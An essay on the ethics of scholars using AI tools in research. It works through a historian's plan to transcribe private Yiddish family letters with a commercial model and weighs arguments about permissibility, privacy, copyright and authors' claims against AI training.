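# Ethical Limits on the Resources Scholars May Use: When Is It Permissible to Use AI Tools in Research?

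## What counts as a research resource, and how an AI tool depends on other people

Research ethics deals with how scholars should treat the people they study, their colleagues and their readers. It also covers the resources scholars use. A research resource is anything a scholar draws on to produce work, such as a book, a set of measurements, a museum object, a telescope, a statistics package or an hour of a colleague's time. Most resources raise no moral difficulty, but some do, however useful they are. A stolen diary may answer a biographer's question exactly, and an assistant who works unpaid for fear of a bad reference may do excellent work.

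The permissibility condition is the claim that a scholar may use a resource only if that use is morally permissible, however useful the resource is. This can look like a truism, yet people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) in research often start from the tool's usefulness. A contributor to the BMJ blogs argued that if scholars aim to advance knowledge and a tool helps them do that, they should use it. The philosophers Clay and Ontiveros compared the likely effect of AI on philosophy to that of writing. They argued that philosophers have a prima facie obligation, one that holds unless something outweighs it, to put real effort into developing and using AI. By contrast, two Cambridge academics, McPherson and Candea, in their March 2024 manifesto *AI and scholarship*, wanted colleagues to settle whether generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) belongs in their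 work at all before asking how to use it.

### A historian and 2,000 letters

In an invented case, a historian has access to 2,000 private letters that members of an emigrant family wrote to one another between the 1920s and the 1960s, and that a granddaughter later gave to an archive. Some are in English, but most are in Yiddish, which the historian reads slowly. The letters mention debts, a failed marriage and an illness that the family hid, and a few of the people in them may still be alive. The historian wants to photograph the letters and upload them to a commercial language model, a program that produces text in reply to text or images and runs on a company's computers. The model would transcribe, translate and summarise them.

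Suppose the letters average three pages and each page takes her twenty minutes to transcribe by hand. That comes to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The historian Mark Humphries, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, put the cost of machine transcription in late 2025 at about one US cent a page, or some $60 for her collection.

Many people already do something similar. Marshall's *The Letters Survived. The Yiddish Didn’t. Then Came AI* (2026) describes how Felicita Trueblood received about 50 pages of old letters at a family reunion in 2013 but could read them only once AI was able to help. In January 2026, library staff in Virginia photographed special-collections documents, including handwritten letters, and uploaded them to four commercial tools to compare the results, according to UVA Library's *Gamechanger*. The University of Southampton's *AI reads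 centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026) reports that historians scanned some 100,000 pages of port records and used AI to extract the data, with manual checks. The newest models can do much more than transcribe. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a Napoleonic code from 1809 in six hours. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) describes using the same model to trace a Latin passage of Isaac Newton's to its source, a French alchemical text.

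The quality of the historian's transcript would depend heavily on the letters. Humphries and Lianne Leddy ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro ten times over 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It got 1.67% of characters wrong, or 0.69% when they excluded errors in punctuation and capitalisation and places where the original is ambiguous or illegible. But in *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the same model had a character error rate of 28.5% on handwriting, and no other model in that comparison did better. The two tests differ in their documents as well as their languages, so the gap does not show how much accuracy the model loses outside English, but it is reason enough not to assume that the English figure applies to Yiddish.

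The kind of mistake matters too. *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 models on handwritten documents, and the best model scored 71.85%, against 77.09% for people. Between 63% and 79% of the models' errors were "prior-driven", meaning that the model wrote what usually comes next instead of what was on the page. Such errors are hard to catch because they read smoothly. For this reason, the team that built the digital assistant for civil rights archives described in *Lighthouse* (2026) kept its faulty 2018 transcripts of 19,504 documents, preferring lost information to invented information.

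That was a judgement about usefulness. Even if the new transcripts had been flawless, the researchers could still have asked whether it was right to produce them that way.

### Four questions about one use

The historian's plan raises four separate questions: whether it is lawful, whether it complies with the policies she works under, whether it is honest towards her readers, and whether it is morally permissible. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all of them.

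The relevant law is mainly copyright and data protection. Copyright in a letter usually belongs to the writer and then the writer's heirs, not to whoever owns the physical letter, and in many countries it lasts for seventy years after the writer's death. Policy means the rules of a scholar's university, her funder, the archive and the journal. Honesty concerns what readers will believe about how she arrived at her text. The philosophy journal *Ethics* adopted rules in December 2025 under which an author who presents an AI tool's sentences as her own commits plagiarism, whether or not it is illegal (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, 2025).

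A use is morally permissible when no moral requirement forbids it. It need not be admirable or even sensible. Moral permissibility is also distinct from compliance with the law or with institutional rules. A university may ban a tool that the law allows. The historian could disclose every use of AI in a footnote and still have betrayed someone whose illness the letters describe. Whether an unlawful use can be permissible is more contested. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* (2025), Rob Hughes thought that uploading someone's manuscript without permission probably infringes copyright, and separately that it is morally wrong. Richard Y Chappell thought that appeals to copyright deserve little moral weight here, and said the same of publishers' attempts to close shadow libraries, the websites that distribute books and papers without permission.

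University guidance treats some of these matters separately. Duke University's *Using Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence) tools in research* mentions compliance and ethics as two concerns. Eacersall, Pretorius and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Ethical Challenges in Generative AI-Enhanced Research*, give researchers seven steps, with separate ones for policies, social impacts, disclosure and user agreements. They recommend a balanced approach to social impacts but don't say how bad the impacts would have to be before a researcher should not use the tool.

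Chappell holds that "acts are permissible unless there's some reason why not", so anyone who objects to a use of AI must point to a legitimate interest that it threatens. A pseudonymous commenter replied that new technology calls for precaution, and that those who want to bring it into scholarly work should first show that it helps. On either view, one needs to know whose interests an AI tool affects, which requires some knowledge of how companies make and run it.

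### How companies build and run a language model

Building an AI tool starts with collecting training data, the texts, images and other material from which a model learns its behaviour. Developers gather web pages, books, articles and computer code, some under licence and much of it without asking. Eacersall and colleagues also list pirated material and what users type in. Chloë Farr and her co-writers explain in Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) that developers who had used up the web turned to scanned documents, which drove much of the recent progress in reading them. This stage affects authors, translators, artists and publishers, and anyone whose private details appear in the collected text. McPherson and Candea add a complaint specific to scholars, who insist on citation but would be relying on tools that do not credit the works behind them.

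In training, the developer's computers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts each token well from those before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, the procedure lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. $L$ is small when the model is seldom surprised. The finished product is a file of weights and contains no shelf of books, though a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Training on prediction also explains the smooth errors in transcription: a misspelt word in a letter is improbable, and the model tends to replace it with the probable one. Authors have a second stake here if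 their sentences can come back out. So do people who live near data centres or bear the effects of a warming climate, because training takes a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling.

After this process, a model can continue text but answers questions poorly. Developers therefore pay people to write sample answers, mark the better of two answers, and label violent or abusive material so that filters can catch it. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kinds of answer. This labour is called data work, and the workers have an interest in fair pay and in not spending their days with disturbing material. The philosopher Martin Sticker applies Kant's ethics to these workers in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026). Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating people as mere means, and Sticker thinks that AI may endanger some workers' standing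 as more than mere means.

The historian comes in only at this stage, when she uploads a photograph of the letter with an instruction (together, the prompt). The company's servers turn both into tokens, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Humphries estimates that a page takes about 1,700 tokens of input and 500 of output. The weights don't change, so the model learns nothing from the letter at this point. But a copy of the letter has left the archive, and its writer, the people it describes and the archive itself all have a stake in where it went. The historian's eventual readers have a stake in the accuracy of the reply.

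The provider's contract and the user's settings determine what happens to the prompt afterwards. The company may delete it, keep it for a time, let staff review it, or add it to the training data for a later model. Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, whose guidelines set off the exchange between Hughes and Chappell, wrote that services such as ChatGPT keep uploaded files indefinitely and then train on them. Chappell answered that users of ChatGPT and Claude can switch this off. Daniel Weltman noted that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had recently widened its use of customers' data, and that users may not want to trust a company's assurances. Portmore's statement was too sweeping, since practices vary with the product, the settings and the date. But Weltman's worry is fair, because, as Eacersall and colleagues point out, providers can change their terms and outsiders can hardly verify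 that nothing leaks.

The same is true of specialised tools. Customers of Transkribus, a transcription service popular with historians, can train a model on their own collections, but Farr reports that the company keeps the model and the documents used to train it. A scholar who wants to avoid this can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on her own computer.

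### Upstream wrongs and point-of-use duties

An upstream wrong is a wrong done in making a resource, before a scholar uses it. For example, a developer may have copied a novelist's books unjustly, or underpaid the people who rated answers, before the historian opened the program. She did not commit such wrongs and cannot undo them, so her moral question is whether using the product involves her in them.

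The scholar's use of the letters is her own act. A point-of-use duty is one she owes directly to someone affected by a particular use, such as a correspondent who wrote in confidence. If she breached that duty, she would be the wrongdoer, with the company as her instrument or partner.

These are different, because either can change while the other stays the same. If she downloads an open-weight model with a bad history and runs it on a computer with no internet connection, the letters are as safe as they were in the archive, but the novelist's complaint is unchanged. If a scrupulous company trains a model entirely on licensed texts, with well-paid workers, but keeps every prompt, the correspondent has something to object to even though the novelist does not.

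The distinction is unclear in two cases. If the company trains its next model on the historian's prompts, her breach of duty becomes an upstream wrong for anyone who uses that model. And she causes the electricity use for her own 6,000 pages when she runs the tool, but it is hard to name anyone to whom she owes a duty not to use it.

### Who could object to the historian's plan

Having an interest does not by itself give someone a right, and some of the objections below may fail. They are the objections that someone could raise with her.

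| Who could object | On what ground | Where the complaint arises |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving correspondents, and people the letters describe | They wrote or confided in private, and nobody asked them before a company received the text | Point of use |
| Heirs of dead correspondents | They may hold the copyright, and care about the family's privacy | Point of use |
| The archive and the granddaughter | They gave access on certain terms or understandings | Point of use |
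| Readers of the finished history | Invented or smoothed-over passages, or a machine translation that the historian does not disclose | Point of use |
| Authors, translators and others whose work is in the training data | Use without permission, credit or payment | Upstream |
| Data workers | Low pay, harmful material | Upstream |
| People who bear the environmental costs | Electricity, water and emissions | Mostly upstream, partly use |

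The granddaughter's agreement would not settle the matter, because she can speak for herself and perhaps for her grandparents' estate, but hardly for the neighbour whose debts are discussed in three of the letters. It is also unclear who could be listed in the fifth row. Transcribing old handwriting is skilled work that people have long done for one another, often without pay. *Gemini as Transcriber?*, an essay on documentary editing, notes that the US National Archives had recruited thousands of volunteers for it by early 2025. The researcher cannot find out whether their transcripts helped to train the model she wants to use, because Google does not publish Gemini's training data. A Yiddish translator she would otherwise have hired might also object, though losing a possible commission is not obviously a wrong, and it fits neither kind of complaint.

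Meeting one objection can make another worse. If the historian runs a small open model on her own machine, she protects the correspondents but gives her readers a less reliable text, because most of the open models in *METATR*, especially the smaller ones, did markedly worse on handwriting. She could instead use the method in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, comparing transcripts from Google's and Anthropic's models and checking by hand wherever they differ. That catches mistakes but also sends the letters to a second company.

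## Must a use be permissible before its usefulness counts?

A language model would save the historian most of her 2,000 hours, but many people could object to her using one. What she should do depends on whether the time saved can outweigh their objections or counts for nothing until she has answered them.

### From progress to obligation

The most developed argument from usefulness is that of Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, which they finished soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. They had in mind tools that would recommend literature, summarise it, trace how one position bears on another, put arguments into formal logic, or answer as Philippa Foot might have answered. The argument has six premises (P) and three conclusions (C):

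- **P1.** Philosophers with such tools would be significantly better at finding rivals to their own views, finding relevant literature, spotting their mistakes, having new ideas, asking good questions and arguing for their conclusions.
- **P2.** If P1 is true, they would be significantly more likely to arrive at philosophical truths, or at least to get further on the way to them.
- **C1.** So philosophers with the tools would be more likely to do so than philosophers without them.
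- **P3.** Philosophy progresses when philosophers grasp more truths or get further on the way to them.
- **C2.** So philosophy would probably progress significantly more with the tools than without.
- **P4.** AI will probably be good enough for this within ten years.
- **P5.** The tools will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them and theorise about them.
- **P6.** Philosophers should put effort into progress in proportion to how much a given method lets them increase it, at least insofar as they should be doing philosophy.
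- **C3.** So philosophers should put significant effort into developing and theorising about such AI now, and should use it once it exists, with the same proviso.

P4 has come true early. In 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who supplied the thesis, compared his role to that of a heavy-handed PhD supervisor. P1 looked doubtful for a while. The 21 professional philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) found the models of the time poor aids to critical thinking because they were too neutral and too servile. Those models are now more than two years out of date, so the interviews are weak evidence against P1 today.

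P3 is more contentious. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, denied that philosophy will ever yield a "pile of truths". He wrote that its main disputes have gone on for millennia and that, like literature, it expresses a particular person's outlook and voice. One commenter called this a selection effect, noting that whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question and left philosophy because people made progress on it. Another, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers at least accumulate results about which arguments fail, and that AI should be very good at finding more such results. Clay and Ontiveros can accept that suggestion, since P3 counts partial progress. They also say that truth is only one of philosophy's purposes.

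The argument's moral force depends on P6, which Clay and Ontiveros defend by pointing out that better philosophy improves other academic research, public debate and sometimes policy. To derive an obligation from this value, they rely on the principle that one should try to increase value where the net gain would be great, with effort in proportion to the gain. This is weaker than a duty to maximise value, which would also support the obligation but which they think is too demanding to defend in the paper.

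### What "prima facie" leaves open

Clay and Ontiveros use "prima facie" in the sense of the philosopher W. D. Ross, for whom a prima facie duty contributes to what a person ought to do but doesn't settle it. C3 therefore doesn't imply that any particular philosopher ought to use a chatbot.

They say the duty can give way to other obligations. A philosopher who ought to be taking a partner to hospital, for example, should not be advancing philosophy at that moment. They also say the duty falls on philosophers as a community, like the duty to study ethics or the history of philosophy, and lapses once enough of them have acted on it. Someone who avoids AI for reasons of conscience therefore does not breach it if plenty of colleagues use AI.

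Their principle concerns net value, so harm to authors, data workers or correspondents must be counted. But the paper contains no estimate of any such harm, so it can't show that any given tool has positive net value.

A deeper problem is that P6 covers progress by "a given method" without limiting the method. Reading a rival's private email might advance a debate by years. Clay and Ontiveros could answer that there is a prima facie duty to read it, which the rival's right to privacy overrides. Others would say there was never even a slight duty, because a gain from spying does not count at all. The spying is wrong on both answers, but only the first implies that a sufficiently important discovery would justify it.

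Goldstein claims more bluntly, in a comment that Kaufman quotes with derision, that researchers have a duty "to use all of the resources available to us". This duty extends to stolen diaries if "available" means whatever a scholar can get hold of. If it means only what a scholar may rightly use, the claim is harmless, but it can't support the use of AI until someone has shown that the use is permissible.

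### Three readings of the permissibility condition

Hardly anyone would deny the permissibility condition in so many words. The disagreement is over whether usefulness helps to make a use permissible.

Someone who treats permissibility as a side constraint rules out some uses however useful they are, and compares benefits only among the rest. The computer scientist Bowman (2026) takes a similar view in *Against Vibes Part 2*. He believes that a person who has a harmless option must not cause harm, and that no amount of pleasure makes up for harm. Yet he finds no general duty to avoid generative models, arguing that electricity can come from clean sources and that whoever submits a careless paper is to blame for it, whatever program produced it. He does rule out giving power to the AI industry, for instance by repeating its claims uncritically.

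Whether a strict ethic is strict about AI therefore depends on what its constraint protects. Bowman's protects people from harm, and it is hard to see what harm the correspondents would suffer if a company deleted the historian's files unread. A constraint against breaking confidences would still forbid the upload. Kantians have had a similar disagreement. Sticker would rather start from the ban on treating others as mere means. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) reply by defending an argument from each person's duty to cultivate their own capacities. On their approach, the historian might owe it to herself to improve her slow Yiddish, an objection that only she could raise.

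Others treat each objection as a pro tanto reason, one that has some weight but can be outweighed. On this view, the benefits help determine whether a use is permissible, so permissibility can't be settled first. The relevant benefit is the advantage over the next best method. Suppose the historian would need 300 hours to correct a transcript from the commercial model and 700 to correct one from a small model on her own computer. Using the commercial model would save her 1,700 hours over working by hand, but only 400 over using the small model. Only those 400 hours can justify the extra risk to the correspondents.

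A third group of writers base the limits on the scholar's job. The journal editors whose discussion appears in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) mostly judged AI assistance by whether the named authors understood the work, had checked it, had contributed something identifiable of their own and could answer for every claim. Trotta (2025), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, would restrain AI in research to protect what he takes to be academia's main aim, advancing knowledge for humans. Such limits bind people only in their professional role. The granddaughter who gave the letters away may ask a chatbot what her great-uncle wrote and be content with the answer, but a historian who cites that answer without looking at the letter has failed at her job.

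The three readings disagree about what the historian may do:

| What she might do | Side constraint against passing on confidences | Weighing pro tanto reasons | Limits of the scholar's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload every letter and check the transcripts | Impermissible if the letters expose living people who have not agreed | Probably permissible if the company deletes the files and no private method is nearly as good | Permissible if the archive's terms allow it and she can vouch for the text |
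| Run an open model on her own computer and check the transcripts | Permissible | Permissible, and the better choice if the extra correction is bearable | Permissible |
| Run an open model on her own computer and cite its summaries of letters she has not read | Permissible | Depends on how badly the errors could mislead | Impermissible |

She could compromise by uploading only the harmless letters. To identify them, she would have to read all the letters, which is the slow work she hoped to avoid, but a rough transcript from the private model might be good enough for sorting.

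A mix of the three readings suits this case best, because the objections are so different in kind. A person can hold that betraying a living person's secret is impermissible, that the electricity for 6,000 pages is a modest drawback to weigh against the benefits, and that a scholar must be able to answer for her text. Each reading gives odd results if applied to every objection. A strict constraint on confidences would protect a remark about somebody's cold as firmly as the hidden illness. If the scholar only weighs reasons, the correspondents have less protection the more important her book is. A rule about her role might be satisfied by a carefully checked edition of letters that she should not have shared.

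Rights also limit Clay and Ontiveros's argument. If an objection can be weighed against the tool's benefits, progress counts in favour of the tool from the start. But if using the tool would violate someone's right, progress instead gives the scholar a reason to look for another method or ask for consent.

### Does a wrong spoil the knowledge?

Suppose the historian betrays a confidence by uploading the letters and gets back a perfect transcript. There is a strong case that the betrayal reflects on her but makes the transcript no less accurate, since anyone with the photographs can check it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who grants that "a sound argument is a sound argument" whoever or whatever produced it. In the comments that July, Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis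 would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. Readers could check such a proof without knowing how the developer had obtained the AI's training data.

Judging permissibility and usefulness separately also makes for better criticism, because someone who objects to how a scholar got a result doesn't have to pretend that the result is wrong. The two judgments differ in the historian's case, where the model that best protects the correspondents produces the worse text.

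Schwitzgebel nevertheless thinks that how a text was produced matters to its readers. Because they can't check everything in the little time they have, knowing that an expert chose the words gives them some evidence that the text deserves attention, even if a machine could have produced the same words. He adds that agreeing with a generated sentence takes much less thought than writing one. Dale E. Miller replied that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that human authorship adds little. A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician disagreed, because published papers vary so much and the author has usually thought hardest about the subject. Whoever is right, Schwitzgebel's argument concerns machine authorship rather than wrongdoing. It would apply to a model built without wronging anyone, but not to stolen human prose.

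The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) suggests a closer connection between permissibility and usefulness. The lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin that evaluates AI systems, asks how research can be transparent and reproducible when it relies on opaque commercial models that keep changing, and how far to trust findings from models that their makers have since withdrawn. When a company keeps its training data secret, novelists cannot find out whether it copied their books, and researchers cannot find out whether the model had already seen the passages they are testing it on. Sometimes the wrong itself distorts the evidence. The assistant who works unpaid for fear of a bad reference may also report the results the professor wants.

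So a wrong damages knowledge only when it affects the evidence, and a critic should be able to explain how it does. The historian's betrayal hardly affects her evidence, since she can keep the photographs, record which model she used and check the transcript. Those steps don't make the betrayal any less bad. But if families hear that private letters went to a technology company, fewer of them may give letters to archives, which would limit what later historians can learn.

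### Who has to justify what

Much of the dispute about AI in research is over who must make their case first. Chappell presumes that acts are permissible unless something counts against them, so the objector must go first. In the comments at Daily Nous, he applied this presumption to consent as well. He argued that others need an author's consent only when a legitimate interest of the author's is at stake. An author who hates Microsoft has no such interest in whether a referee opens the paper in Word, and so can't forbid it.

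Will Conner had objected that when he shares a draft, he trusts the recipient not to pass it on to other people or language models. Kenny Easwaran suggested an interest of the kind Chappell wanted. An AI company might like an early look at work by Geoffrey Hinton or Alison Gopnik, though he thought this would be irrelevant for well over 90% of philosophy papers. Chappell asked how this differed from keeping a paper critical of Google on Google Drive. Easwaran answered that authors decide whether to use Google Drive, whereas the referee decides whether to upload the paper to an AI tool.

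Like Easwaran's authors, the correspondents would have the choice made for them, here by the historian. Keeping an illness private is plainly a legitimate interest, so objectors to her use can meet Chappell's demand in one sentence, after which his presumption has no further bearing on the case. The demand is harder to meet for people who can't find out what a company did. A novelist can hardly show that a developer copied her books if the developer won't say what it copied. Requiring her to make her case first rewards the developer's secrecy, and this seems the best reply to Chappell.

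The AI Accountability Lab puts the burden on the user. It doesn't hold that every use does harm, but its default is non-use, because it wants any use to be a deliberate decision. It asks its researchers to consider four things:

- **Motivation.** Why are they using the tool, and what skill or learning do they lose by it? The lab advises them to write down their reasons.
- **Alternatives.** Could another method or a local expert do the job?
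- **Type of task.** The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings. It is more open to using it for code that a researcher has designed.
- **Degree of use.** How much are they handing over, and is it routine or intellectual work? The lab rules out heavy use altogether.

The historian would get a mixed answer. Her motive is respectable, since she could hardly read the whole collection without AI, but she would have to explain why she didn't hire a Yiddish translator. Transcription might pass as routine work, but using summaries to decide which letters matter probably would not.

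One objection to the lab's default is that doing without AI also has drawbacks. If nobody transcribes the letters, the family's history may stay unwritten, and a rule that covers only the use of AI doesn't account for that loss. There is also a tension in the lab's statement, which cites labour exploitation and environmental harm as reasons why responsible use is difficult "if not impossible", while most of its questions concern the researcher's own skills and accountability. A good answer to those questions doesn't improve a data worker's pay. The questions make sense if the lab regards the wider harms as weighty reasons that a very good use could outweigh, but if it regards them as a constraint, it needs to settle whether the use is permissible before asking them.

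Chappell and the lab disagree less than they seem to. He is making a claim about what makes an act wrong, while the lab is choosing a procedure for busy people to follow. Someone could agree with him that no use is wrong without a reason and still adopt the lab's default, because people seldom look for reasons against something that saves them a year's work.

In *AI is here to stay*, Mitchell-Yellin (2024) complained that universities had skipped the question of whether using AI is permissible. He is a philosopher who directs his university's teaching centre, and he kept receiving invitations to learn how to use AI responsibly. He compared this to discussing the ethics of meat only by asking how to eat it responsibly. Many people will go on eating meat, but that doesn't show that they should. He also noticed that the universities of Michigan and Texas both call climate change one of humanity's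 greatest challenges, while their pages on generative AI left out the technology's environmental impact.

The best answer to the analogy came from a reader, who replied that AI takes many forms and has good and bad uses. Every ordinary meat dish requires a dead animal, but the objections to an AI tool change with the model, the material and the task, so a single verdict on "using AI" would be too crude. Mitchell-Yellin avoids such a verdict, since he grants that some uses may be worth their drawbacks and doesn't ask every university to ban AI. His point still holds if scholars consider each use separately and ask whether to use AI as well as how.

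Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for refusal in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter to Dutch universities. They asked the universities to resist AI in their software, ban it from student assignments, stop normalising the industry's hype, protect the freedom of staff to enforce such standards, and support critical thinking about AI without industry money. They likened AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries, which sell harmful products for profit. In a longer paper that followed, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues rejected the idea that universities must embrace whatever the industry calls the future. Much of the argument rests on the scholar's role. They wrote in the letter that the duty of educators is to cultivate critical thinking and intellectual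 honesty.

A psychology blogger replied in Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025) that Guest and colleagues treat all AI use as uncritical. The blogger, who is not a native English speaker, uses AI to polish prose so that reviewers will judge the ideas rather than the fluency, and trains students to question AI as they would an opponent. These are one person's examples, without measurements, but they show that careful use exists. The signatories also wrote that a model's output is at best accidentally true, which can't be right about a tool that gets fewer than 2% of characters wrong when transcribing old English handwriting. Bowman points out that objections based on poor quality stop applying as the models improve. Improvement doesn't answer the objection that students will never learn to write, and may make it more pressing.

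Oil is a better comparison than tobacco, because it is very useful and much of its harm falls on other people. Yet few people who want to end the use of oil think a historian does wrong by taking a bus to the archive. The comparison supports demands on universities and governments more than it supports prohibiting each scholar from using AI, and Guest and colleagues address most of their requests to universities.

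Dingemanse, one of the signatories, would drop the question of permission altogether. *Don't seek permission, center values* describes a discussion in which someone asked whether it was acceptable to use a language model for a first attempt at a literature review. Others answered that models summarise unreliably, that nobody can tell what they leave out, and that reading is a skill worth keeping. The questioner then suggested using one for programming, met more objections and backed down again. Dingemanse thinks such conversations should begin from the values of good research, not from the technology. He takes five values from the Netherlands code of conduct: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. *Principles, standards and measures*, from NWO-I, the organisation that runs the Dutch Research Council's institutes, describes them as virtues that help a researcher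 make the right choices. Dingemanse would have scholars ask whether each use helps or hinders them in living up to these values.

A historian who compares two models' transcripts and checks every difference by hand is more scrupulous than one who relies on her own tired eyes. Such care can improve research and count in favour of using AI. But she could do all this, report it honestly and still have sent a living woman's medical history to two companies. Dingemanse explains responsibility as concern for the environment and accountability for what one publishes, neither of which obviously covers the woman. He asks his questioners why they need his permission. They don't, but the historian may need the woman's permission to share her medical history.

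## Do authors have a moral claim against AI training on their work?

Unlike the woman in the letters, who never published her medical history, the novelists and scholars whose books were used to train the model published their work and expected strangers to learn from it. If they have a complaint about training, it can't simply be that someone learned from their work without asking.

A court ruling would not settle the moral question. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that American copyright law had never had to decide whether a company may train a language model on nearly everything people have written. They infer that authors had no legal right to rely on companies not doing so. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the official documents it examined dealt almost entirely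 with money, and that none applied authors' rights to attribution and integrity (protection against distortion of their work) to training.

The main difficulty with objecting to AI training is that people learn from one another's work all the time. The historian learned how to build an argument out of letters by reading historians she had never contacted, and some of their phrasing is probably in her own prose. If taking patterns from other people's work without permission is theft, then most education is theft. So the objector must either find a morally important difference between the historian and the model, or show that the developer did something that would also be wrong for a person to do.

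### Goetze on stolen labour

In 2022, Jason Allen won a fine arts prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made largely with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Many artists were already calling such programs theft, and *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) works out what that charge could mean. Goetze writes mainly about pictures but draws the same conclusion about ChatGPT and other models built from writing that companies took without permission.

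AI training does not steal pictures as a heist would, because the artists still have them. Theft could also mean plagiarism, which is wrongly taking credit for another person's work. A model sometimes reproduces a training image almost exactly, but Goetze considers this too uncommon to support a general charge of plagiarism. When a student hands in a generated picture as her own, the wrong is her deceit. Imitation of style is a more serious problem. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts, and he reported less interest in his commissioned work. The company disabled this use of his name only after he objected in public. Yet beginners have always copied their heroes, and the line between inspiration and imitation is blurred.

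Goetze therefore rests the case on a third meaning, stolen labour. The argument adapts John Locke's account of property:

1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials she has a right to use mixes her labour with them, and so owns the result.
3. Artists work on materials that are open to everyone, such as language, ideas and works out of copyright, so they own what they make.
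4. AI developers use these works without permission to build a product.
5. Someone who makes a product from another person's property without permission has no right to do so, however much work he adds. A baker who steals a farmer's grain has no right to the cake.
6. So the developers have no right to build models from the artists' works.

Goetze sets aside Robert Nozick's objection that it is unclear what it means to mix labour with a thing. The fifth step is the more pressing problem, because an artist can still sell a picture that has been used for training, whereas a farmer can't sell grain that someone else has baked. And if every use without permission is theft, then artists also steal when they study each other's pictures. Goetze accepts that this would be absurd, but replies that training differs from human borrowing in what artists have agreed to and in how it distributes opportunities.

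Artists share their pictures knowing that other artists will learn from them, and generally welcome it. They had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion, and until recently most artists didn't know this was happening. Goetze compares the artists to people who post on Facebook to keep up with friends and then find that the company uses their posts to target advertising.

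This explains why a developer might have to ask when a fellow artist need not. But the lack of an accepted practice can't be enough to make a use wrong. When literary scholars first used computers to count the words in large collections of novels, hardly any novelist had expected it, and it is hard to say whom they wronged. Goetze needs to add a reason why authors would mind. The argument does rule out the excuse that authors agree to training by publishing. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes statements on the copyright pages of novels that forbid the use of the text to train AI. A sizeable minority of recent books have one. The statements probably lack legal force, but nobody can claim that authors who include them tacitly consented.

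Goetze's argument about opportunities starts from Locke's condition that anyone who takes from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. An image generator doesn't use pictures up, but it draws on a vast number of them at once and works much faster than any person, so artists lose the chance to earn a living while large companies profit. Goetze adds that repeatedly ignoring artists' wishes damages their self-respect.

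Goetze concedes that the loss of opportunities would be unjust even if the companies paid royalties, so this part of the complaint doesn't depend on the companies having taken anyone's work. A generator trained only on the work of long-dead painters could put illustrators out of business without using any of their work.

### Shoemaker on weavers and free-riders

Shoemaker made this objection in a 2024 article on the moral foundations of copyright. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, takes from it the point that artists commonly, and perhaps unavoidably, learn from and imitate one another. Shoemaker imagines an illustrator who lives on commissions until his fans start generating pictures in his style. The illustrator could complain that he is losing business, that the AI company is profiting from his effort without paying him, and that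 he no longer controls his style.

Shoemaker takes artists' loss of business seriously but doesn't think it has anything to do with theft. Power looms also took business from weavers, and society should help displaced workers whether or not copyright covers what they produce. For the complaint about unpaid effort to succeed, artists would need a right over almost every use of their pictures, much like a patent on an invention. Human artists would then need licences from whoever had inspired them, and struggling artists would probably pay the big sellers more than they received. Imitating an artist's style is also different from passing work off as that artist's. Kant thought that an unauthorised publisher wrongs an author by making him speak to the public against his will, but training doesn't show the work to anyone.

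Shoemaker also denies that a model contains copies. Suppose a visitor to the Louvre fills a notebook with general descriptions of the sculptures' heights, materials and curves, and how these go together, then sells it to a sculptor. The notebook isn't a copy of any statue. The comparison is fair for most of what a model learns, but not for passages it has memorised. The visitor also entered the museum honestly, whereas some developers used pirated books. Getting books this way may be wrong even if learning from them is not.

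The comparison with weavers is weaker because the power loom wasn't made from their work. The program that Rutkowski's customers could use instead of hiring him was trained partly on his pictures. Human imitators also learn from him and compete with him, but each needs years of practice and can take only so many commissions. So illustrators have a complaint that weavers didn't have, and its strength depends on how far the program replaces them.

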